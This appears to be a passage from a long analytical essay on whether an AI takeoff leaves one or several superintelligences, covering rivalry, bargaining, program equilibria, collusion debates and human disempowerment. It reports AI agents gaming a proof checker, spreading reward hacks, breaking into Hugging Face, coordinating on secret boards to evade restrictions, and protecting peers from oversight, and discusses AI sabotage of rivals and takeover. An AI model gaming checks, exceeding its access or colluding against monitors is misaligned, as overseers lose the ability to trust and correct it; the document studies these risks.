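The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formula, because both AGIs spend the same time in it. Bostrom had argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader has a head start of six months. An AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, where it begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the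 crossover.

Bostrom's point fits the formula, because a more capable AI should need less time to attack or defend, while the lag stays the same. If an attack takes 200 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 90, the follower is ready on day 140 and survives. If a faster takeoff produces AIs that attack and defend ten times as fast, the attack is over by day 20, but the follower doesn't finish its takeoff until day 90. So a fast takeoff favours a single winner, provided it speeds up the attack.

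Many ways of gaining power wouldn't speed up that much. An AI seeking political influence would have to wait for elections, and one trying to buy up the world's chips would first have to earn the money. Sabotage is the main exception. An AI that broke into a rival's computers could delete its models, or add small errors to its training code that nobody noticed for months. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, so such a break-in is plausible. Security that keeps a rogue AI out of a company's computers would also protect the company from a leading rival, which would help several developers stay competitive.

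It is hard to tell whether attack or defence is quicker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. A simple calculation shows why. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability q, the attacker finds on average

100 × q × (1 − q)

flaws that the defender missed. That is about one flaw if q is 1% and 25 if q is 50%, but only 0.1 if q is 99.9%. Two superintelligences that both searched very thoroughly might therefore be safer from each other than two weaker AIs.

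But the defender also has to install the repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An AI company can update its own computers much faster than Firefox updates reach all users, so the study probably overstates the danger to a well-run rival.

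More rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader had a 90% chance of defeating each rival independently, it would have a 59% chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all the rivals used the same software, these chances wouldn't be independent, because one flaw might be enough to defeat them all.

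The leading AGI may also be unsure that it is ahead. In a fuller version of the model, each AGI weighs the likely results before it acts, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that doubt about who is ahead makes defending more attractive. When the first AGI knows its position, they expect it to attack in most cases unless failure would leave it much worse off, for instance if the survivors would refuse to trade with it.

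A system that takes the lead might not use it to stop its rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Human governments have allies, voters and scruples that a power-seeking AI might lack, but the example shows that a four-year lead doesn't have to end in an attack.

### What keeps rivals in the race

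In practice, developers affect each other's progress. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and even a rumour can help, as it did when OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Rival developers also buy chips from the same few suppliers, which have good reason not to depend on a single customer.

Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from another company's model and trains its own model on them. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn why it works so well. Distillation keeps followers close only while the leader sells access to its best model. During an intelligence explosion, a company might keep its newest models to itself for months, and a rival would then have to steal the weights. A successful theft would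 give the rival everything the leader's models had learned up to that day.

Weaker developers could also join forces, as players of strategy games do when the strongest player can beat any one of the others. If strength simply added up and were proportional to A, two followers together would outmatch a leader that was 1.8 times ahead, but it would take eight to outmatch one that was 7.6 times ahead and 526 to outmatch one that was 525 times ahead. An alliance therefore has to form early, which is difficult if the leader makes most of its progress in secret.

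Concentrated computing power makes it harder for followers to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as short of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. In the growth model, a developer with ten times as many chips would finish the 7.7-year path in 1.9 years, even without a head start.

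A government could also remove rivals by taking them over. In 1942 the US Army took charge of atomic research under way at several universities, and the following year Britain agreed to combine its project with the American one. A government that did the same with AI companies would gain their combined chips and researchers and end their rivalry, even if their models were equally good. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that this prospect could lead other states to threaten or attack it first. They also think that the spread of technology could help preserve the balance between states, and that progress in fields where defence is easier could make that balance more stable.

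### Can several survive a fast takeoff?

The calculation so far supports a common view that several leaders will remain only if takeoff is slow. The speed that matters on this view is the speed of progress after AIs take over most AI research. AI might transform the economy gradually before then, but explosive progress afterwards would still compound small differences between developers. Several leaders would remain mainly if progress never became explosive, perhaps because computing for experiments was too scarce.

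This view is probably right about developers that work in isolation and start several months apart, but a fast takeoff could still leave several leaders in other cases. Two developers might begin it at almost the same time. If the lag were two weeks instead of three months, the leader in the example would be only about five times ahead with five weeks left. Progress might also level off before the leader could use its advantage. Or several developers might start from the same discovery because somebody had published or stolen it.

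The AIs themselves might slow the takeoff. An advanced AI has some reason to worry about building a successor with different goals, just as people do. If the leading AIs agreed to delay further improvements until they could make them safely, progress might still look explosive to people but leave enough time for several AIs to keep pace.

A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee several leaders either. If one developer had more chips than a rival, and its algorithms therefore improved tenfold a year while the rival's improved fivefold, the ratio between them would double every year and reach about a thousand after ten years. If AI workers are also easier to coordinate than human ones, the larger company would have fewer of the management problems that usually give smaller competitors a chance.

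### How close the leaders are now

Today's two leading models come from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). These two and four other models were also tested on a set of Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

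The previous generation was nearly as close. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, scored 162. At 14 points a year, a two-point difference is about seven weeks of progress. Even that lead may not be real, because the uncertainty in these scores is larger than the difference. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166.

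Which system leads also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If an intelligence explosion depends mostly on writing and testing software, the company with the best overall score may not be the one that pulls ahead.

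Models that anyone can download, known as open-weight models, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out in November, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

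Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points, in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters most for sabotage. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

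All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is three months behind but improves half as fast needs six months to reach that level, and by then the leader has improved further. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025. Every frontier model in that period came from the United States.

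A seven-month gap would widen greatly in an explosion. With five weeks left in the earlier example, the leader would be about five times ahead of a developer that had started two weeks behind, and about 15,000 times ahead of one that had started seven months behind. An explosion that began from today's positions might therefore leave two or three American companies close together in the lead, with everyone else far behind. There would be several leading AIs, but one government would have authority over all the companies that owned them.

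The lead may be larger than public scores show, since companies have stronger models that they haven't released. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before anyone else could measure it. Two companies that release similar models in the same month could be months apart in their internal development.

### How rivalry changes the pace

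The number of developers also affects how fast takeoff is. Rivals have a reason to hurry, and competition attracts investors who might not have paid for a single project. But companies that keep their research secret have to make the same discoveries separately. Suppose five equal developers share nothing. If they merged and pooled their computing, the growth model with a = 0.6 implies that the new project would progress

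5^0.6 = 2.6

times as fast as each of them had before. If rivalry had led each of the five to buy five times as many chips as it otherwise would, a merged project without that pressure would lose the whole advantage, because each rival would then have as much computing as all five would have pooled.

A merged project could also be more careful. If it used 40% of its computing for safety research, it would still progress 1.9 times as fast as each of the five did when using all of its computing to make AI more capable. Whether it would do so depends on who ran it and what they wanted. It would have less reason to rush a model through testing to beat a competitor, but it would also lose the competitors who might have noticed its mistakes.

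A developer with no hope of winning may still have a reason to race, because staying close behind shortens the time in which the leader could act unopposed. If each developer reasoned this way, they would all speed up and skimp on testing, and several would end up sharing the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a similar problem with encouraging more projects. New entrants would shorten the lags between developers, but they would also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to find and disable it.

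Merging projects within one country removes this pressure only if nobody abroad is close. The wartime atomic project had no serious rival in the United States or Britain, yet its scientists rushed because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Germany was far from building one, but they didn't know that until late in the war. AI developers who didn't know how far their foreign rivals had got might hurry for the same reason, even if they were many months ahead.

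## Would many superintelligences cooperate, and would they still be many?

If a takeoff leaves several superintelligences in the lead, each has to decide whether to fight the others or share the world with them. Fighting wastes resources the winner could have used, so there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer. Humans still fight wars, though, even though there is nearly always such a deal for them too.

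### What a fight is worth

Suppose two systems want the same 100 units of computing power. A fight would destroy 30 units, and the stronger system would have a 60% chance of winning the other 70. The value of fighting is therefore

0.6 × 70 = 42 units for the stronger system

0.4 × 70 = 28 units for the weaker one

Any split that gives the stronger system between 42 and 72 units is better for both than fighting. If they shared the 30 saved units equally, the stronger system would get 57 and the weaker one 43. A less destructive fight leaves less room for a deal. If fighting destroyed only five units, the stronger system would want at least 57, and the weaker one would concede no more than 62.

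In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when a deal would be better for both. One of his answers was private information. Suppose the weaker system doesn't know whether its rival would win 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, fighting is worth 56 units to the rival and only 14 to the weaker system. Offering 56 units would satisfy the rival in either case and leave the weaker system with 44. Offering 42 would leave it with 58, but the more powerful rival would refuse and fight. If the weaker system thinks there is a 20% chance that it faces that rival, the low offer is worth

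0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 14 = 49.2 units

to it, so it makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. The rival could announce how strong it is, but it would have a reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing. It could prove its strength by revealing how it would attack, but then the weaker system could prepare a defence.

Fearon's other main answer was that nobody can enforce the deal. Suppose the two systems agree on 57 and 43, but the stronger one is improving faster and in a year will have a 90% chance of winning a fight. Fighting would then be worth only seven units to the weaker system, so the stronger one could demand the other 93. If the weaker system doesn't believe a promise not to do so, even a sincere one, it may prefer to fight now, while fighting is still worth 28 units. An intelligence explosion would make this problem worse, because the balance of power could change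 within weeks.

Fearon also considered prizes that the two sides can't divide. They could draw lots for such a prize, with odds that reflect their strength, but the loser would still have to honour the result.

Bargaining is harder with three systems. Suppose any two of them can overpower the third, and a fight again destroys 30 units. If each holds a third of the resources, two attackers can raise their joint holdings from 66.7 units to 70. If the fight destroyed 40 units, they would end up with only 60, and the equal split would be safe.

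A superintelligence should be better than a human government at estimating a rival's strength, but a superintelligent rival would also be better at hiding it. Greater intelligence on both sides therefore doesn't clearly make private information less of a problem.

### Reading each other's code

Software systems might solve both of Fearon's main problems if each could inspect how the other makes decisions. Suppose two equally strong systems have agreed to split the 100 units evenly, but each could launch a surprise attack. The table shows what the first system would get.

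| | The other keeps the deal | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The first keeps the deal | 50 | 10 |
| The first attacks | 60 | 35 |

Each system does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 35 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the two meet repeatedly and a victim can always retaliate, they can sustain the deal as long as the chance of another round is at least 40%. But repetition doesn't help against an attack that would destroy the victim, because the victim couldn't retaliate.

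Now suppose that each system submits a program to decide for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. One such program keeps the deal if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both systems submit it, they get 50 each. If one submits a different program, the other's program attacks, and the system that switched gets at most 35. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, as defined in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). The idea is old, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

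If programs keep the deal only with identical programs, a single extra space would start a war. A more flexible program keeps the deal 1% of the time without checking the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations keeps the deal without checking. This takes 100 steps on average, and then every program in the chain copies that choice. Against a program that always attacks, the flexible program keeps the deal only 1% of the time. Other designs keep the deal if they can prove that the other program will. Programs that simulate and programs that use proofs can also cooperate with each other, so rivals wouldn't have to agree on a design first.

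Being able to read a rival's code doesn't guarantee peace. Two programs that always attack are also a program equilibrium, because neither side gains by stopping alone. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give examples of programs that can read each other's code and cooperate when one might expect them to attack, and of others that do the reverse. They think game theory still predicts such outcomes poorly.

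A superintelligence built from neural networks would also be much harder to understand than these short programs. Its decisions would depend on a vast number of weights, and even a rival that had them all might be unable to prove what the system would do. Two superintelligences could avoid this by building a simple device to enforce their deal, such as one that controlled all their weapons. They would then need to understand the device rather than each other. But each would also have to be sure the other had no weapons outside the device's control and no hidden data centre where it could make some.

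### Would they leave people out?

A deal between superintelligences could be bad for everybody else. Drexler, who proposed the AI services described earlier, argued in 2022 that superintelligent systems used to check each other need not collude, particularly if they differ in their training and knowledge and if people reward them for exposing each other. Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all gain by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can stop them.

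A simple model shows how much similarity matters. Suppose 20 systems could take over the world and get five units each, but only if none of them warns people. If each independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all 20 do is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 95%. With five families of four identical systems, it is 77%.

Similarity also affects how large a reward people would have to offer an informer. If the systems are independent, one that keeps quiet succeeds only if the other 19 also keep quiet, which has a 38% chance. Its expected share is therefore about 1.9 units, so a guaranteed reward of two units would be worth more. If the systems were so similar that it could be nearly certain the others would keep quiet, the reward would have to be close to five units. People would also need to convince the informer that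 they would keep their promise, and an informer that expected to become much more powerful than people might prefer to wait.

Yudkowsky would reject the independent probabilities. He expects superintelligences to predict one another well enough to cooperate only with those that will cooperate in return. People couldn't join such an agreement because they couldn't predict the AIs. If people did understand AIs that well, he argues, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need several to watch each other.

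Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach calls for something like a theorem. He also objected to treating every superintelligent system as a mind with its own goals. A system might design a machine or look for flaws in a plan at a superintelligent level, within fixed limits on time and resources, and have no use for a share of the world. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could stop somebody from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems first to plan and build strong defences. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer, though still not safe, to build a single AI that thought only about one engineering problem, because AIs that watch each other for deception have to think about deception.

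Yudkowsky is right that 20 systems are no safer than one if they all have roughly the same goals and people are an obstacle to them. But his argument depends on the systems having lasting goals that a takeover would serve, an assumption Drexler rejects. The ability to cooperate also doesn't determine who cooperates with whom. An AI whose goals were closer to people's than to its rivals' might side with people if they had something to contribute.

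### How today's agents treat each other

Current AI agents have cooperated, copied each other's misconduct and reported it, sometimes within the same hour. Google DeepMind ran 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71 mathematical problems, and its institute published an essay called *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). They were told that any attempt to get round the checking system would earn no credit.

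In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking system. The library automatically shared that agent's false proofs, other agents learned the trick from them, and within half an hour they had used it to "solve" the other 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
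| Refused and protested | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 protested and 14 cheated. Some sent bug reports, which nobody was reading, and one announced that it would stop work until the organisers restored integrity. Only the first agent to submit a proof got credit for it, so honest agents saw others claim the problems while they worked. One agent that had given in to cheating wrote that it needed to cheat faster.

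All 100 agents used the same weights but did not all act together, which is evidence against the idea that copies will do so automatically, although the agents had different mathematical personas and discovered the cheating at different times. Most of the cheating wasn't collusion in the usual sense, because the cheats were competing with each other for credit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, and that the trick spread through the shared channels, where other agents also exposed it.

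Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of imitation directly, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

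Agents that knew about the cheating were far more honest in DeepMind's experiment than in Vaid's. One likely reason is that DeepMind's instructions forbade cheating, while Vaid's agents had heard that passing the tests was enough. If so, a group of agents' behavior depends heavily on which rules they think apply and whether anybody seems to enforce them. Neither result is a fixed fact about how AIs treat each other.

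Some agents have also organised themselves without being told to. Clark describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers to a task and shared ways around their restrictions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes the written reasoning of an agent that decided to continue the attack because its peers were doing so.

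These incidents come closer to the collusion Yudkowsky fears, since the agents worked together against their owner's rules. They show that agents can find each other and share work without being asked. But these agents had the same owner and nearly the same task, so they had little to bargain over, and rivals with different goals might behave differently.

If people use AIs to check each other, the AIs have to be willing to report what they find. A study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song found AI models protecting other models, and Song warned that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report a peer's failures. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) also quotes critics who think the results may owe more to the experiment's setup than to any real tendency to cooperate. DeepMind's whistleblowers reported copies of their own model without being asked,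 which is evidence that AIs can be willing to report their peers.

Experiments like these also reveal little about long relationships between rivals. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings on a forum, for example, the agents all had the same instructions and a single job. Unlike an agent that exists for an afternoon, a superintelligence that controlled a country's worth of computers for years would have a reputation to protect. It would also have more to lose in a fight and much more to gain from a successful betrayal.

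### AI that learned alone

Developers could train AIs to deal with each other, but most training still rewards a model for solving tasks that don't react to it, such as tests with fixed questions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a superintelligence trained this way would probably not be cooperative. Once a model is in use, people, institutions and other AIs respond to what it does, and the patterns it learned may stop holding.

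Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems make phantom bookings at restaurants to secure tables for their own users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its job perfectly. Making one of them cleverer would probably lead the others to adapt faster, which is why Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining.

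Cooperation here means the process by which a society settles on a good arrangement when several are stable. For instance, driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable, and even a superintelligent driver should drive on the left where everyone else does. An agent can't bring about a better arrangement through ability alone if everyone has to switch together.

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that even AIs with good values may behave badly as a group unless something rewards restraint. For example, if 90 of 100 fishing boats turn back to spare some whales, the other ten get the catch, and fewer captains may turn back next time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also describe failures that can't be traced to any single agent in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

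Trivedi and colleagues' argument gives good reason to expect accidents, but little reason to rule out collusion. They cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being taught to cooperate, which benefited sellers at their customers' expense. An AI could similarly cooperate well with other AIs while cooperating badly with society.

The argument's conclusion also follows partly from how it defines the AI. In the extreme case, Trivedi and colleagues describe an AI that can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own deployment. A real superintelligence would have read a great deal about negotiation, markets and arms races. It might anticipate many of those responses, but knowing what its rivals will do wouldn't give it a way to trust them.

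Google DeepMind's work contains both this argument and a possible reply to it. Four of the five people who wrote the paper work there, and one of them, Joel Leibo, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. Bratton and colleagues call for people to learn how to orchestrate and govern societies of agents. Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence could emerge from such a society. It would have to deal with other agents from the start. But this answers the argument only if the agents learn from those dealings. If a company trained each agent alone and connected them afterwards, the agents would bring the same habits with them.

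### When a group becomes an agent

Systems that cooperate closely enough may become a single agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In an October interview (*Q&A*, 2026), Franklin and Rachman asked List whether this also applies to swarms of AI agents. He said that an agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. The Roman Catholic Church meets these three conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even though it may flow in patterns that nobody planned.

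A group can make better judgements than its members without being a single agent. List described a study of multiple-choice exams in which a political scientist created an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. This student did much better on average than the real ones, but a set of popular answers has no goals and doesn't act.

A group agent also needs a way to keep its views consistent, which ordinary voting doesn't guarantee. Suppose three AIs will build a power station together only if it is both safe and affordable.

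| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should they build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the power station is safe and a majority thinks it is affordable, yet a majority votes against building it. To act coherently, the group needs a rule for resolving the contradiction. If it votes only on safety and cost and then draws the conclusion, it will build a power station that two of its three members oppose. Such cases led List and Pettit to argue that a group's views can't always be inferred from its members' views.

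By these standards, two superintelligences that divide 100 units and then leave each other alone are still two agents. If they set up a joint body to detect and punish cheating, that body might itself meet List's conditions, because it would have information, a goal and the means to act. In that case there would be three agents. The joint body might also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it could prevent any threat to its supremacy, even though the two superintelligences still wanted different things.

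OpenAI's agents are a borderline case. Their message board gave them a shared picture of their situation, and they acted together to pass a test. It is hard to tell from their messages whether the group had a goal of its own or thousands of agents had the same one. It would be a sign of a group goal if the group kept to a plan after most of its original members had gone, as a company does when its staff changes.

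### Copies and mergers

Copies of one AI may have nothing to bargain over. Two copies might both want to cure a disease and, like the more generous pair of twins in the first section, not care which of them succeeds. Either could then give the other all 100 units. But if each copy wants its own customer to win, their interests conflict as any other rivals' would.

Copies might cooperate even when their goals conflict, because they reason alike. In the surprise-attack example, suppose each copy thinks there is a probability r that the other will make the same choice as itself. Keeping the deal looks better if

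50r + 10(1 − r) > 35r + 60(1 − r)

which is true when r is above 77%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good argument. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so some of them would say that each copy should attack, whatever the other is likely to do. Copies that accept the argument would get 50 units each, and copies that reject it would get 35.

Systems with different goals could agree to become one by building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, handing over everything they control and shutting themselves down. This would solve the problem of promises, because neither system would be left to break the deal when it became stronger. They would have to write the compromise carefully, though. Suppose the successor gives a weight of 57% to the first system's goal and 43% to the second's, and maximizes the weighted total. If every unit of resources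 is always worth the same to each system, the successor would give all 100 units to the first. It would split them 57 to 43 if their value to each system rose with the logarithm of the number of units, so that each extra unit was worth less than the last. Otherwise, the two systems could specify the split directly.

Each side would also need to be sure that the successor had the goals they had agreed on. People don't yet know how to guarantee this for the AIs they build, and a superintelligence may find it hard too. A system that couldn't be sure might prefer a peace in which it kept its own weapons, even though keeping them would use up resources. Mergers are therefore more likely if superintelligences become very good at building AIs with exactly the goals they intend.

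After a merger, the successor could still run a million instances with different training and methods, all working towards the agreed compromise. It would keep the advantages of wide search and parallel work, with much less risk of war. The instances would still be many, but they would share one set of goals and act as a single power.

A partial merger may be more likely. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Superintelligences might form similar blocs, each closely united and bargaining with the others. The danger of war would then depend more on the number of blocs and how destructive a fight would be than on how many AIs each bloc contained.

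## What would one or many mean for people?

Superintelligences could change the world enormously and still leave people worse off. If people receive all the world's income today, then

people's income compared with today = growth of the economy × people's share of it

If the economy grew 100-fold and people's share of it fell to 5%, they would be five times as rich as before. If their share fell to 0.5% with the same growth, they would be half as rich as before.

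People could also lose their say in what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Either could happen with one AI in control or with many.

### One power in control

Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers might fail to solve. In the surprise-attack example from the last section, if a singleton took more than 25 units from anyone who attacked, each rival would do better to keep the deal, whatever the other did. A singleton could enforce limits on dangerous research in the same way, and nobody would have to skimp on testing to stay ahead of a competitor.

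The same power would make a singleton's mistakes hard to correct. If a world government had made the laws of 1800 permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Instead, countries abolished it at different times, and campaigners in one could point to the example of another. A singleton could still correct itself, since a world republic could hold elections and a machine could consult people. But it would have to recognise the mistake and want to fix it, and an AI with the wrong goals would not regard them as a mistake.

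A singleton would also decide who benefits. Shares in an AI company would be worth only what the singleton chose to honour. It could end poverty if it wanted to. Giving eight billion people $50,000 a year each would cost $400 trillion, which is more than three times what the world now produces but less than 4% of an economy 100 times as large.

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still be a disaster for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. A ruler with AI police and soldiers wouldn't need their cooperation.

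### Wages in a world of copies

Competition would spread power among many AIs, but it could leave people unable to earn a living. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. This model, called an em (short for emulation), has the skills and habits of the person scanned, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can copy it. If one em trains as a lawyer, a million copies can start work as lawyers.

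Hanson explained to the technology site Gizmodo how competition would set an em's pay:

wage = cost of running the em + (cost of training it ÷ number of copies) + any extra needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job

Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run an em and $1 million to train one, and a million copies share the training cost. Each copy then costs $1,001 in its first year. If the job paid $10,000, people would keep adding copies until almost no profit was left. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware, or $4,000 here. A person doing the same job would have to accept the same pay.

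Hanson nevertheless expects people as a group to get rich quickly, because they would own part of an economy that doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold. Even if people's share of its wealth fell from 100% to 1%, they would still own about 41 times as much as before. He therefore advises people to acquire assets that don't depend on wages. Anyone who has only their labour to sell would need help from those who own assets.

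Hanson thinks people might become like today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. This comparison is more reassuring if the AIs are ems (emulated human brains), because in his scenario ems eventually retire too and so have a reason to protect retirees' property. An AI that never expects to retire has no such reason.

Hanson also assumes that ems arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. Language models have already made that unlikely, but his wage argument works for any worker that is cheap to copy. The argument depends more on competition, because a single company that owned every copy could keep pay higher by running fewer of them. Hanson says strong global coordination could also limit copying, but it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Many competing powers would struggle to provide that surveillance.

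How far wages fall also depends on how quickly businesses can build everything else that workers need. Epoch AI argues that human wages could crash if the supply of AI labour grew much faster than physical capital, such as railways, because each extra worker would then add less. In a standard textbook model where workers receive 60% of income, wages change in proportion to

(capital per worker)^0.4

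If AI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 while capital grew only tenfold, capital per worker would fall to 1% of its present level and wages to about 16% of theirs. Wages wouldn't fall for this reason if capital kept pace with the workforce, and better technology could raise them.

People without wages would depend on their property and on the deals they could make with it, and AI agents might do the bargaining. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each person got a stronger or a weaker model at random. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model didn't notice they were doing worse and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. In a competitive world, much of the gain might therefore go to whoever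 could afford the best agent.

Hanson's forecast also shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is good. In his world, most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. He judges that world favourably because it contains so many minds that find their lives worth living. Someone who cares mainly about people, or who thinks a life lasting one working day is a poor life, could accept every forecast in the book and still hope that such a world never comes about.

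### Losing control without a takeover

Hanson expects property rights to survive competition among AIs, at least for people who own something. Andrew Critch is less optimistic. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI is responsible.

In one scenario, companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop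 them. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen that people need and machines don't.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks and governments adapt for a while, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. The result is the same each time because the competitive pressure is the same. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant after one person wanders off. If one company were shut down, its rivals would take over its customers. So he wants people to reduce the pressure to compete as well as build AIs that care about human survival.

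Competition is only part of the cause of the disaster, though. Nobody in the story understands what the companies' AIs are really trying to do, so the developers have also failed to give them the right goals. If each AI faithfully served its company's shareholders, they would presumably object to running out of oxygen, but they might still be unable to prevent it, because a company that cut its own pollution would lose sales to the others while the air improved only slightly.

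Critch also describes a war that nobody wants. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't help if the AI misinforms them and their orders are to retaliate.

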